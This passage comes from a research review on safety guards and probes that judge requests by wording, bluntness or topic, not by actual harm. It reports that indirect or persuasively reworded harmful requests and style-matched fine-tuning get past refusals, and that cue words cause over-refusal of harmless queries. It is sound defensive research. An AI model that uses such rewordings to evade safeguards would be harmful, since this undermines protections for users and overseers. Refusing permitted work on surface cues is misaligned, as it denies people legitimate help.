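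Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models correctly labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use that ability. However, this test has the same flaw as the probes, because it compares blunt harmful requests with ordinary harmless ones, and a model that responded to bluntness would also do well.

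### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A fairer test gives the probe harmful and harmless requests that share a topic and form. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) had language models write such pairs and reviewed each pair by hand. One request in a pair might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it in an authorised investigation. The probes used a difference-of-means direction computed from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, with final punctuation removed. Schwarz set each probe's cutoff to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts and applied it to 70 pairs.

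| Model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on matched pairs | Harmful flagged (of 70) | Harmless flagged (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes flagged nearly every request on a dangerous topic, including most of the legitimate ones. They flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, whereas the probes trained by Wang and colleagues flagged 40% to 80% of them. A probe's training data therefore seems to strongly affect how it responds to alarming words in a harmless question.

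The activations still contained some information about the requested action. Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner 83% to 93% of the time. Two word-frequency classifiers trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts ranked the pairs correctly only 59% and 70% of the time, and their AUROC on the pairs was close to chance (0.535 and 0.567). The probes therefore detected something beyond vocabulary, even though no single cutoff separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones well.

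Probes trained on matched pairs did much better. On the three models Schwarz tested, these probes had an AUROC of at least 0.980 on held-out pairs and 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. This could mean that the activations contain the distinction and the original probes were trained on the wrong data.

However, text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also scored 0.865 to 0.955 across the four collections. The activations had no reliable advantage over them on the main 70 pairs. A model wrote all the pairs, so its wording may have revealed the labels, as it can in any synthetic dataset. The two requests in each pair also ask for different actions, which takes different words.

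### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in which a few fixed formatting tokens follow each user request. They compared the activations at the request's last token with those at the last formatting token.

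Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations at the last token of a request tended to group requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last formatting token, the activations instead grouped requests by whether the model refused them. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

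Steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they designed a test in which the two should have different effects. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of the request as well as its likelihood of refusing.

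Other results separate harm from refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal representation of harm hardly changed. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful requests were as easy to detect in "abliterated" models, whose weights are edited to remove the refusal direction, as in the unedited assistants, with AUROC within 0.003. In three of four model families, a direction taken from the base model also detected harmful requests almost as well in the assistant, so much of the information about harm appears to exist before safety training.

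Models may not have a single "harm direction." Llorente-Saguer extracted directions from the same layer of the same models in two ways, using either the last token or the highest value across all tokens. The resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. This would be less surprising if each method found a different mixture of harm and the features that accompany it than if both recovered one pure concept of harm.

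The jailbreak results of Zhao and colleagues are consistent with such a mixture. The harm reading often stayed high when a jailbreak placed a harmful request inside an elaborate template, but it became harmless for some jailbreaks that used persuasion to reword the request. A template usually leaves the original blunt request in the text, so a detector of bluntness could flag the template prompts and miss the reworded ones. A classifier built on the harm reading still caught 42% to 75% of the successful persuasive prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 0% to 18%, so the reading contained some information that the guard did not use.

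Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, also found a strong signal of harm despite misleading wording. They trained a small neural network on the last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B for prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, and it separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The dataset includes harmful and harmless requests in both direct and adversarial framings, so framing alone does not determine the label.

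This is better evidence than a probe trained on two unrelated datasets would give, but the training and test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, and Saglam and colleagues note that their safety findings depend on that one source. The original test set also has 2,000 harmful prompts with adversarial framing and only 210 harmless ones, so a classifier can score well overall while misclassifying many of the harmless ones. In use, the classifier became more cautious about harmless prompts with adversarial framing.

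### How the harm reading changes with wording

Karne used the wording ladder of 647 requests to change only the wording of a harmful request, which none of these studies did. Following Zhao and colleagues, Karne derived a harmfulness direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless WildGuardMix prompts and measured each version of each request along it in Gemma-4-31B. The unit is the standard deviation across 10,000 harmless chat messages, so +2 means two standard deviations above their average.

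| Wording | Mean reading, requests Gemma refused | Mean reading, requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | +3.06 | +1.22 |
| Direct | +3.86 | +1.54 |
| Blunt | +4.90 | +1.52 |

The two columns contain different requests, and the figure for blunt requests that were answered is based on only 12. Comparing the same requests across wordings is more informative. For the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when the wording was softened, the reading fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations, and the refusal reading fell by 5.7 in its own units.

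Two probes on Gemma's activations and a version of Zhao and colleagues' classifier caught 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, at a 1% false-positive rate. Three of the four text guards caught more. But Karne built the probes and the classifier from WildGuardMix prompts, so their failures could partly reflect that dataset's wording.

#### Steering a guard towards bluntness

Karne then tested whether wording affects the verdict of a guard, Qwen3Guard. Half of the requests supplied a direction for explicitness, the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne added this change to the activations of indirect requests from the other half, without changing their text:

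h′ = h + α · d

Here h is the original activation, d is the average change from indirect to blunt wording, and α sets how much of d to add. The table shows how many indirect requests the guard flagged, out of those Gemma had answered.

| Share of the change added (α) | Explicitness direction | Same, harm direction removed | Explicitness from harmless text | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
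| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction was the same size as the explicitness direction but had almost no effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the activations in general. For the fourth column, Karne had 450 ordinary harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels and took the explicitness direction from those. Although this direction contained no information about harmful requests, adding it in full made the guard flag 96% of them.

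That direction also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations. Because the reading responds so strongly to bluntness in harmless text, it does not measure harm alone. When Gemma's harm reading is lower for a softer request, part of the drop may come from the change in bluntness, while the underlying information about harm stays the same. The same doubt applies to the steering experiments of Zhao and colleagues, because steering along a direction that mixed harm with bluntness could also change a model's judgement.

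After Karne removed the harm direction, the explicitness direction still raised the flag rate to 85%, while the harm reading hardly changed. Bluntness can therefore affect the verdict without acting through the measured harm direction. However, Karne notes that the activations may still contain information about harm elsewhere, so the result is consistent with the shortcut explanation but does not prove it. The experiment used one guard and one way of finding directions, and Karne did not try steering single layers.

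### Whether harm is absent or outweighed

The evidence suggests that information about harm is present in most cases but that wording outweighs it. About half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered had a harm reading above that of 90% of ordinary chat messages. The answered requests averaged +1.22, well above the ordinary level but below the +2.11 cutoff that would flag only 1% of harmless messages. If a guard adds evidence of harm to evidence of bluntness, an indirect request could fall short of its cutoff in the same way, and steering towards bluntness would make up the difference.

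Topic alone could produce the same moderate reading, as it could with WildGuard's scores. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Schwarz's matched pairs, where probes trained on unrelated data usually scored the harmful request above a harmless one on the same topic.

Information that one method misses can also become easier to extract. *Prompted to Discriminate* reports that adding a short classification question after a prompt consistently improved probes on benchmarks outside their training data. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness and repeated the harm reading. The gap in that reading between the indirect requests that Gemma refused and those it answered shrank from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations, and the share of answered ones above the reading's 1% cutoff rose from 13% to 95%. These figures come from one training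 run, and 450 of the 647 requests were in the training data, so they probably overstate the effect on new requests.

The evidence is weaker for assistants than for guards. Karne steered Qwen3Guard but not Gemma. Gemma's harm and refusal readings fell with softer wording, but no experiment has added bluntness to an assistant's activations and checked whether it then refused an indirect harmful request it had answered before.

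## Evidence from real users' requests

Most of the harmful requests in the experiments so far came from benchmarks or from models rewriting benchmarks. To test whether guards and assistants fail the same way with real users, researchers need requests from people who wanted an answer, with reliable labels for the harmful ones. Such datasets exist, but the methods used to gather and label them tend to leave out indirect harmful requests.

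### Where real requests come from

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used labelled collection of 10,166 opening messages that people sent to a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. The website told users that it collected their messages and might publish them, so people with something to hide had a reason to go elsewhere. The messages are almost all in English. Because the collection includes only opening messages, it misses users who approach a harmful subject gradually.

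Four researchers labelled the messages but did not read all of them. They filtered the messages with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, and counted any that scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic, which removed 4,668 of the 7,599 messages in the first round. In a trial, the filter would have missed only one of 48 toxic messages, but a toxicity scorer is likely to rate a politely worded harmful request near zero. The definition of toxicity also comes from research on offensive social media posts, so it may not cover a courteous request for help with fraud. In the finished dataset, 7.1% of messages are labelled toxic.

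WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are much larger logs, and they too contain only conversations that users agreed to share. They also differ from each other, so the cutoffs Karne set on WildChat flagged too many LMSYS messages.

Company logs cover ordinary customers, but outsiders rarely see them, and harmful content is rare in them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At those rates, finding 100 examples by reading prompts at random would take about 250,000 prompts for self-harm and almost 600,000 for hateful threats.

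### Classifiers on ToxicChat

Lin and colleagues trained the same small model, RoBERTa, on several older datasets and on half of ToxicChat, then tested each version on messages from the other half.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| ConvAbuse (people's messages to chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
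| ToxiGen (model-written hate speech) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 |

All the classifiers trained on other text did much worse than the one trained on ToxicChat. The closest was the one trained on ConvAbuse, which also consists of messages to chatbots. The classifier trained on model-written text did slightly better than the one trained on online comments, and caught three times as many toxic messages. The kind of text seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote it.

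These are small models from 2023. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for more recent guards, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, adds scores for its own two guards. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

| Guard | ToxicChat | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
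| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 75.6 | 98.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 83.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| HaloGuard 4B | 84.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

Guards score near-perfectly on benchmarks and much lower on real messages. A style shortcut would produce this gap, but much of it could come from differences in the share of harmful prompts. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms cannot lower a guard's score on them. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. Its F1 would be 93 on a set that is half harmful and 79 on a set that is 7.1% harmful, like ToxicChat, even if it handled the wording of both equally well.

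Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raised its F1 on ToxicChat by 14 points. The switch can only remove flags, so the gain means that false alarms were the larger problem in strict mode. On the Aegis benchmark, the same switch lowered F1 from 91.4 to 76.0, so the two datasets seem to draw the line between harmful and harmless in different places. These results don't rule out missed indirect requests, but the ToxicChat scores are weak evidence for them.

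HaloGuard's higher scores don't cleanly measure transfer from synthetic to real text either. Its developers trained it on synthetic prompts modelled on the style of real ones, including 5,082 records from ToxicChat's training half. The test messages were not in its training data, but they came from the same website and the same two weeks as those records.

The HaloGuard developers also reviewed 1,420 of the guard's errors on English benchmarks and concluded that 77% of its apparent misses were labelling mistakes. For example, "Tell me a joke about men" was labelled harmful. They judged each case by their own policy, which favours their guard. They also reviewed only cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed, so they would have missed any indirect harmful request that both had classified as harmless.

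### Synthetic training data and real test queries

Lakara and colleagues ran a more direct test by training two JPMorgan guards on synthetic unsafe queries and testing them only on real queries. One guard detected prompt injection (467 safe and 114 unsafe test queries), and the other detected off-topic queries (154 safe and 46 unsafe).

The main comparison is between two sets of unsafe training queries. One set comes from the full pipeline, which uses feedback from a second model to make the queries harder to tell from real ones. The other comes from a single pass through the generator. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries.

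| Guard | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, full pipeline | 0.92 | 95% | 0.66 | 76% |
| Gemma-3-1B, single pass | 0.86 | 92% | 0.45 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | 0.73 | 78% | 0.45 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |
| Labelling every query safe | 0.45 | 80% | 0.44 | 77% |

Accuracy is misleading here because the untrained model scored the same as a rule that never flags anything, as the last row shows. That row is calculated from the number of queries in each test set.

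The published scores also allow an estimate of how many unsafe queries each guard caught. On prompt injection, the single-pass guard missed between 26 and 44 of the 114 real attacks, and the full-pipeline guard missed at most 28. On off-topic queries, the single-pass guard caught about two of 46. The full-pipeline guard caught about 22 but wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 safe queries.

The single-pass off-topic result is consistent with a guard that had learned to separate machine-written queries from real ones, a skill that is useless when every test query is real. But the task may also have been hard to define, since GPT-5.2, which received written instructions and no training examples, did no better. Another possibility is that the synthetic queries covered different off-topic subjects from the ones users raised. The improvement from the full pipeline suggests that making synthetic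 queries harder to tell from real ones helps a guard on real queries, though the evidence comes from two small internal tests.

Lakara and colleagues also found confusion between source and label in their own pipeline. When they let the pipeline rewrite the second model's instructions too, the new instructions were to treat real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful. The model had started using harm to identify the source, the reverse of the shortcut they were worried about, so they went back to keeping its instructions fixed.

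### Self-harm queries from three sources

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written queries with two kinds of synthetic queries, generic and grounded. To produce the grounded queries, the method breaks a subject such as self-harm into detailed topics, searches published documents for the groups of people affected, and asks a model to write queries that reflect those groups' concerns and language. The generic queries came from an instruction to act as a "red team tester" and write a self-harm query that would test a safety filter. The human-written queries came from earlier research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums.

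The table shows the share of self-harm queries that each of three unnamed guards labelled safe, which Rashid and colleagues call the bypass rate.

| Guard | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

A bypass rate is a miss rate only if every query should be flagged. The reviewers checked that the queries were about self-harm but did not check whether they were harmful. The NodeSyn instructions did not ask for harmful queries, and some of the resulting queries concern healthcare professionals and researchers, who have legitimate reasons to ask about the subject, so labelling those queries safe may well be correct.

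The comparison between human-written and generic synthetic queries is more directly relevant to the shortcut. Guard C passed 20 times as many of the human-written queries, while the other two guards passed about as many from each set. Guard C applied a policy restricting what a chatbot may generate, including instructions for suicide. A query written to provoke a filter would probably violate that policy, but a forum post from someone in distress might not.

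Rashid and colleagues also tested whether four assistants included a disclaimer when asked for medical advice, using a model to check the answers. The assistants left it out in 18% to 32% of answers to human-written questions and in 5% to 9% of answers to generic synthetic ones. Their instructions for generating the generic questions required an explicit demand for a diagnosis or treatment, which may have prompted the assistants to include disclaimers more often. Some of the human-written questions may also not have needed a disclaimer, and the checking model was wrong in 8.6% of a sample of 700 ratings.

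Rashid and colleagues judged both the human-written and the NodeSyn queries to be more implicit than the generic ones. If they are right, this supports the earlier suggestion that changing the instructions can make model-written requests less blunt.

### Reports from production systems

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained on public datasets performed poorly on the company's production traffic, where prompts were usually longer and often included worked examples. For categories with almost no real data, they started with examples that GPT-3 wrote from a template and people then labelled. The template for self-harm specified the narrator and the type of text, asked for "average, some errors" in the writing, and banned the phrase "self-harm".

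Other synthetic data had mixed effects. Adding 69,000 examples built from contrasting templates, in which the same insult described either a group of people or an object such as a blanket, improved the detection of hateful content, raising the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect classifier) from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance fell when Markov and colleagues added twice as many unchecked synthetic examples as there were labelled ones. They suspect noise in that data. They had taken each label from the instruction given to the generator, so wrong labels could explain the drop just as well as artificial style.

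Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely more heavily on synthetic data. For a version trained to block chemical-weapons information, Sharma and colleagues report that refusals on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the successor. The first figure is an increase and the second is a total rate, but both are close to false-positive rates, because very few users ask for help with weapons of this kind. Training a classifier largely on synthetic text therefore need not cause many refusals of ordinary requests.

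To test how many harmful requests get through, which a low refusal rate does not show, Anthropic relied on people paid to attack the system. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, no one found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The attackers had good reason to disguise their requests, so this is evidence that synthetic training data can produce a robust system, although that version also refused far more harmless requests than later ones. The results don't show how well the input classifier would do alone, because an output classifier also checks the assistant's answers. An answer that explains how to purify a nerve agent contains the dangerous content however innocently the user asked for it, so the output classifier can compensate for an input classifier that judges requests by their wording.

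*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that Google has also added probes to production Gemini deployments. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested failed on unfamiliar text, and Google's could too.

Developers can measure false positives on real traffic, which is plentiful and mostly harmless, but they estimate recall mainly on synthetic prompts and staged attacks. When the training data also pairs real harmless text with synthetic harmful text, these measurements cannot show whether a guard has only learned to tell real text from synthetic.

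### What logs leave out

A company may not solve this by collecting real harmful requests from its logs. It usually finds those requests with a classifier, so people see only the ones the classifier flags.

Suppose a service receives 400 harmful requests, of which 100 are blunt and 300 indirect. If its guard had the recall that Karne measured for Llama Guard 3, 94% on blunt requests and 15% on indirect ones, it would catch 94 blunt requests and 45 indirect ones. Reviewers who read only flagged messages would conclude that about two-thirds of harmful requests are blunt, when the true share is a quarter. If the company then retrained the guard on those messages, the new data would again over-represent blunt requests.

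Random sampling avoids this bias but finds few harmful requests. In the same example, 261 harmful requests would remain among roughly 990,000 unflagged messages, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those messages would expect to see two or three. Recognising them is also difficult when an indirect request reads like an ordinary question.

Markov and colleagues drew some messages at random, some from those their model scored above a threshold, and some from those with the most uncertain scores. This found up to 22 times as many harmful examples in rare categories. But the gain came from the last two groups, and a harmful request with a confidently low score could enter the sample only through the random draw.

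For these reasons, the published evidence from real traffic cannot show how often people make indirect harmful requests or how many of them guards miss. A low rate of detected harm could mean that such requests are rare or that many go unnoticed.

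## Training experiments that create the shortcut

Studies that use reworded prompts, probes or chat logs examine models after training. Two guard models differ in many ways, including their starting model, size, policy and data, so researchers can't attribute a gap in their results to any one of these. To show that a correlation between style and label causes failures, they have to train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in that correlation, then run the same test on every copy.

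Suppose one copy learns from a dataset in which nearly all the harmful requests are blunt and nearly all the harmless ones are not (call it "tied"). Another learns from a dataset of the same size, on the same subjects, in which blunt requests are equally common among both (call it "even"). If r is the refusal rate on harmful requests, the effect of the tie is

[r_tied(blunt) − r_tied(indirect)] − [r_even(blunt) − r_even(indirect)]

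Suppose the tied copy refuses 95% of blunt requests and 45% of indirect ones, a gap of 50 percentage points, while the even copy refuses 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 points. The effect is the difference between the two gaps, 35 points. The even copy's gap has some other cause, perhaps that indirect requests are harder to recognise. General caution raises both of a copy's refusal rates, so subtracting one from the other mostly removes it.

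No published study appears to have run exactly this experiment on safety data. The closest studies either use real safety data but control it loosely, or control their data tightly but include no harmful requests.

### Opening words in a safety dataset

VLGuard is a safety dataset for models that take images as well as text. It pairs unsafe queries with refusals and safe queries with normal answers. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that "what" opens more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share" occurs only in the unsafe ones. Neither word's meaning has anything to do with harm, so both are surface cues.

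Chen and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, with a version fine-tuned on VLGuard. They tested both on the original queries and on rewordings that began with the cue word.

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries answered, original wording | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe queries answered, opening with "what" | 90.3% | 55.0% |
| Safe queries refused, original wording | 0.4% | 4.5% |
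| Safe queries refused, opening with "share" | 0.4% | 91.8% |

The over-refusal result is the stronger of the two. Starting a harmless query with "share" does not make it harmful, and the word did not make the untrained model refuse more, so the trained model's reaction to it came from the fine-tuning. The effect also appeared on harmless queries from another dataset, SPA-VL, where adding the word raised the trained model's refusal rate from 68.7% to 98.9% and lowered the untrained model's from 14.7% to 9.8%.

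The result for unsafe queries is harder to interpret because the untrained model also answered more of them after the rewording. Part of that increase comes from the test, which allowed three attempts at each reworded query and counted the query as answered if any attempt was unsafe. The trained model's rate rose by 55 percentage points and the untrained model's by 26, so at most about half of the trained model's increase is clearly due to the safety training. This estimate is rough because the trained model started near zero and the untrained model near two-thirds.

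Two controls make it more likely that the model had learned a cue. Paraphrased unsafe queries that did not open with "what" remained ineffective against the trained model. An automated attack that appends optimised text to a query raised the model's rate of unsafe answers to only 5.5%, so the model was not fragile in general. When Chen and colleagues also blanked out the opening word, the probability of a refusal rose sharply on unsafe queries that had opened with "what" and fell on safe ones that had opened with "share".

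Chen and colleagues compared models with and without safety training, but they did not train one on a version of VLGuard with balanced opening words. Still, some other property of VLGuard is unlikely to have made the model react to the very words that the counts had picked out. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can produce a shortcut that makes a model accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. It did not compare human-written with machine-written prompts, so it is not evidence about the effect of machine authorship. An opening word is also a very simple cue, whereas explicitness is spread over a whole request.

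### The harmless remainder of a harmful request

Most harmful requests consist largely of harmless content. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, mentions making a video and endorsing a product, and may begin with "Can you help me". If the request is paired with a refusal, training can teach the model to associate refusal with all of these harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls them "refusal triggers" and tests whether they cause over-refusal.

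To extract them, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o did not refuse to answer it, and otherwise tried again. GPT-4o then made each rewrite less similar to the original in three steps. It first changed only the wording, then could drop one person, object or action, and finally could drop any number of them.

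The researchers trained two models to refuse the original harmful requests. One was a Llama 3 model whose refusal behavior had already been removed. The other was Llama 2, trained with a variant of the method that puts a few agreeable words before each refusal. The table shows the share of harmless rewrites each model refused when training weighted refusal examples at 0.2 and harmless examples at 0.8.

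| Harmless rewrite | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same content, new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusals fell as the rewrites moved further from the training requests, as the researchers expected. But rewording the requests without changing their content made almost no difference, so a surface cue cannot explain most of the refusals. The models seem to have learned to associate refusal with the people, objects and actions in the harmful requests. This is a topic shortcut, like the one in Schwarz's probes, which flagged nearly every request on a dangerous subject.

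Part of the fall in the last row probably occurs because rewrites that no longer mention the filing cabinet are less sensitive as well as less similar. Llama 2 refused fewer of these rewrites even before the training.

#### Closeness in activation space

The researchers also checked whether similarity to the triggers predicts refusals on unrelated harmless requests. They defined the similarity between a test request x and a trigger t as the average cosine similarity of their last-token activations over the later layers:

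s(x, t) = average of cos(h_l(x), h_l(t)) over layers l from the 15th onwards

In Koala, a collection of chat-style instructions, the requests that the fine-tuned Llama 2 refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. Each request's closeness was the average of its scores for the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest triggers.

This is a correlation. Because a trigger lies close to the harmful request it came from, the refused requests may have resembled the harmful training data in some other way, such as sentence form. The model in this test had also trained on refusals alone, with no harmless examples to limit them.

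A further experiment comes closer to showing cause because it changed only the harmless half of the data and kept the starting model and refusal examples fixed. With a large generic set of harmless instructions, the Llama 3 model refused 57.2% of the Koala requests. With a much smaller set built from the triggers, it refused 21.1%. When the researchers built the set from the more distant rewrites, refusals rose back to 54.6% and 60.3%. So what a model learns to refuse depends on how closely the harmless examples match the harmful ones in content.

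The size of these effects probably does not carry over to assistants in use. After training with the generic set, the Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, a rate no commercial assistant has. The study counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so it may have misclassified some answers.

### Answer styles learned from harmless data

Training on a dataset that contains no harmful requests can still weaken a model's refusals. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied requests that ask for an answer in a particular form, such as a list. They collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o separate the core subject of each from the words around it. For example, the core of "create a list of healthy snacks" is "healthy snacks".

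Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full requests than to the core alone. The gap tended to be larger in models that put more attention on the surrounding words (rank correlation of 0.46). For the OLMo models, whose instruction data is public, the surrounding words that increased harmful answers overlapped more with that data than those that didn't.

The comparison has a weakness, since a bare noun phrase is hardly a request. A model given only a subject may reply with a definition, which a judge would rightly call harmless. The words around the subject are relevant to the intent because they specify what the user wants done with it. Xiao and colleagues partly address this weakness by reporting that the gap also appeared in a controlled test with style wording they added themselves.

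Their training experiment is the cleanest of those described here. They took 1,000 ordinary instructions, removed any about lists or poems, and wrote each in six ways. One version kept the original wording, one had no style wording, and the other four asked for a list or a poem at the start or end. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, and the researchers filtered out any that touched on safety. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each style, mixed with none, half or all of the plain version, and tested every copy on the harmful requests in all six forms.

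Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful answers in every combination, as earlier work had found. The rise was much sharper when the training data and the test had the same style. Copies trained on lists answered harmful requests for lists most often, and the same held for poems. Adding more plain instructions removed much of this effect. Putting the style words first or last made little difference. Safety weakened least in the copy trained on the varied original wording.

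The subjects, the starting model and the writer of the responses were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the style. The models had learned to answer requests in a certain form, so they also answered harmful requests in that form.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the training with 10,000 instructions per style on three models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests written in the style the model had trained on.

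| Model | List | Poem | News story | Legal document | Shakespearean English | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +26.9 | +29.1 | +39.7 | +70.5 | −6.0 | +11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +28.0 | +39.4 | +34.2 | +56.7 | +13.2 | +36.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +7.5 | +28.2 | +1.6 | +43.7 | +16.0 | +2.9 |

The rate rose in 17 of 18 cases. The exception is a style in which Qwen2.5-3B already answered at least half of the harmful requests before training. Gemma's rate hardly changed for news stories and code. These figures include the general weakening that any fine-tuning causes, so they overstate the effect of matching styles.

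This shortcut is the opposite of the one in WildGuardMix, where words such as "write" and "create" are associated with harm. In ordinary instruction data, the same words begin thousands of harmless requests, so an assistant trained on both kinds of data could learn either association.

### Sentence patterns tied to topics

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, also used ordinary data but controlled it more closely. They tested whether a model would use a sentence's grammar to guess its topic. A sentence pattern here means a fixed sequence of parts of speech, such as a verb followed by an adverb and another verb.

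In one study, researchers built 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately neutral, so an example about a country might say only that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on these examples, then put facts of one kind into the pattern used for another.

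| OLMo-2 Instruct | Own pattern | Another topic's pattern | Own pattern, key words reversed in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7B | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13B | 94% | 40% | 93% |

Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the pattern belonged to another topic. The last column shows what happened when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. The models still gave the original answer about nine times in ten. When the pattern was filled with random words, that rate fell to between 13% and 24%, so grammar alone was not enough to produce the original answer. The largest model depended on the pattern at least as much as the smallest.

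The design accounts for some of this. Because the wording was neutral, the pattern was often the best clue to which fact an example required. The experiment is like a safety dataset in which style and harm coincide completely. It shows that models readily learn from sentence form when form helps predict the answer, but not how often form is predictive in real training data.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same dependence in finished models, using tasks from a public instruction dataset. When judging the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% on familiar sentence patterns to 48% on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36%. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it, so some drop on the others was inevitable. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model trained on those tasks.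 In a case study on refusals, sentence patterns from unrelated training tasks changed how often a finished OLMo-2 model refused harmful requests, greatly lowering the rate in some cases and raising it in others.

### Training on human-written and model-written text

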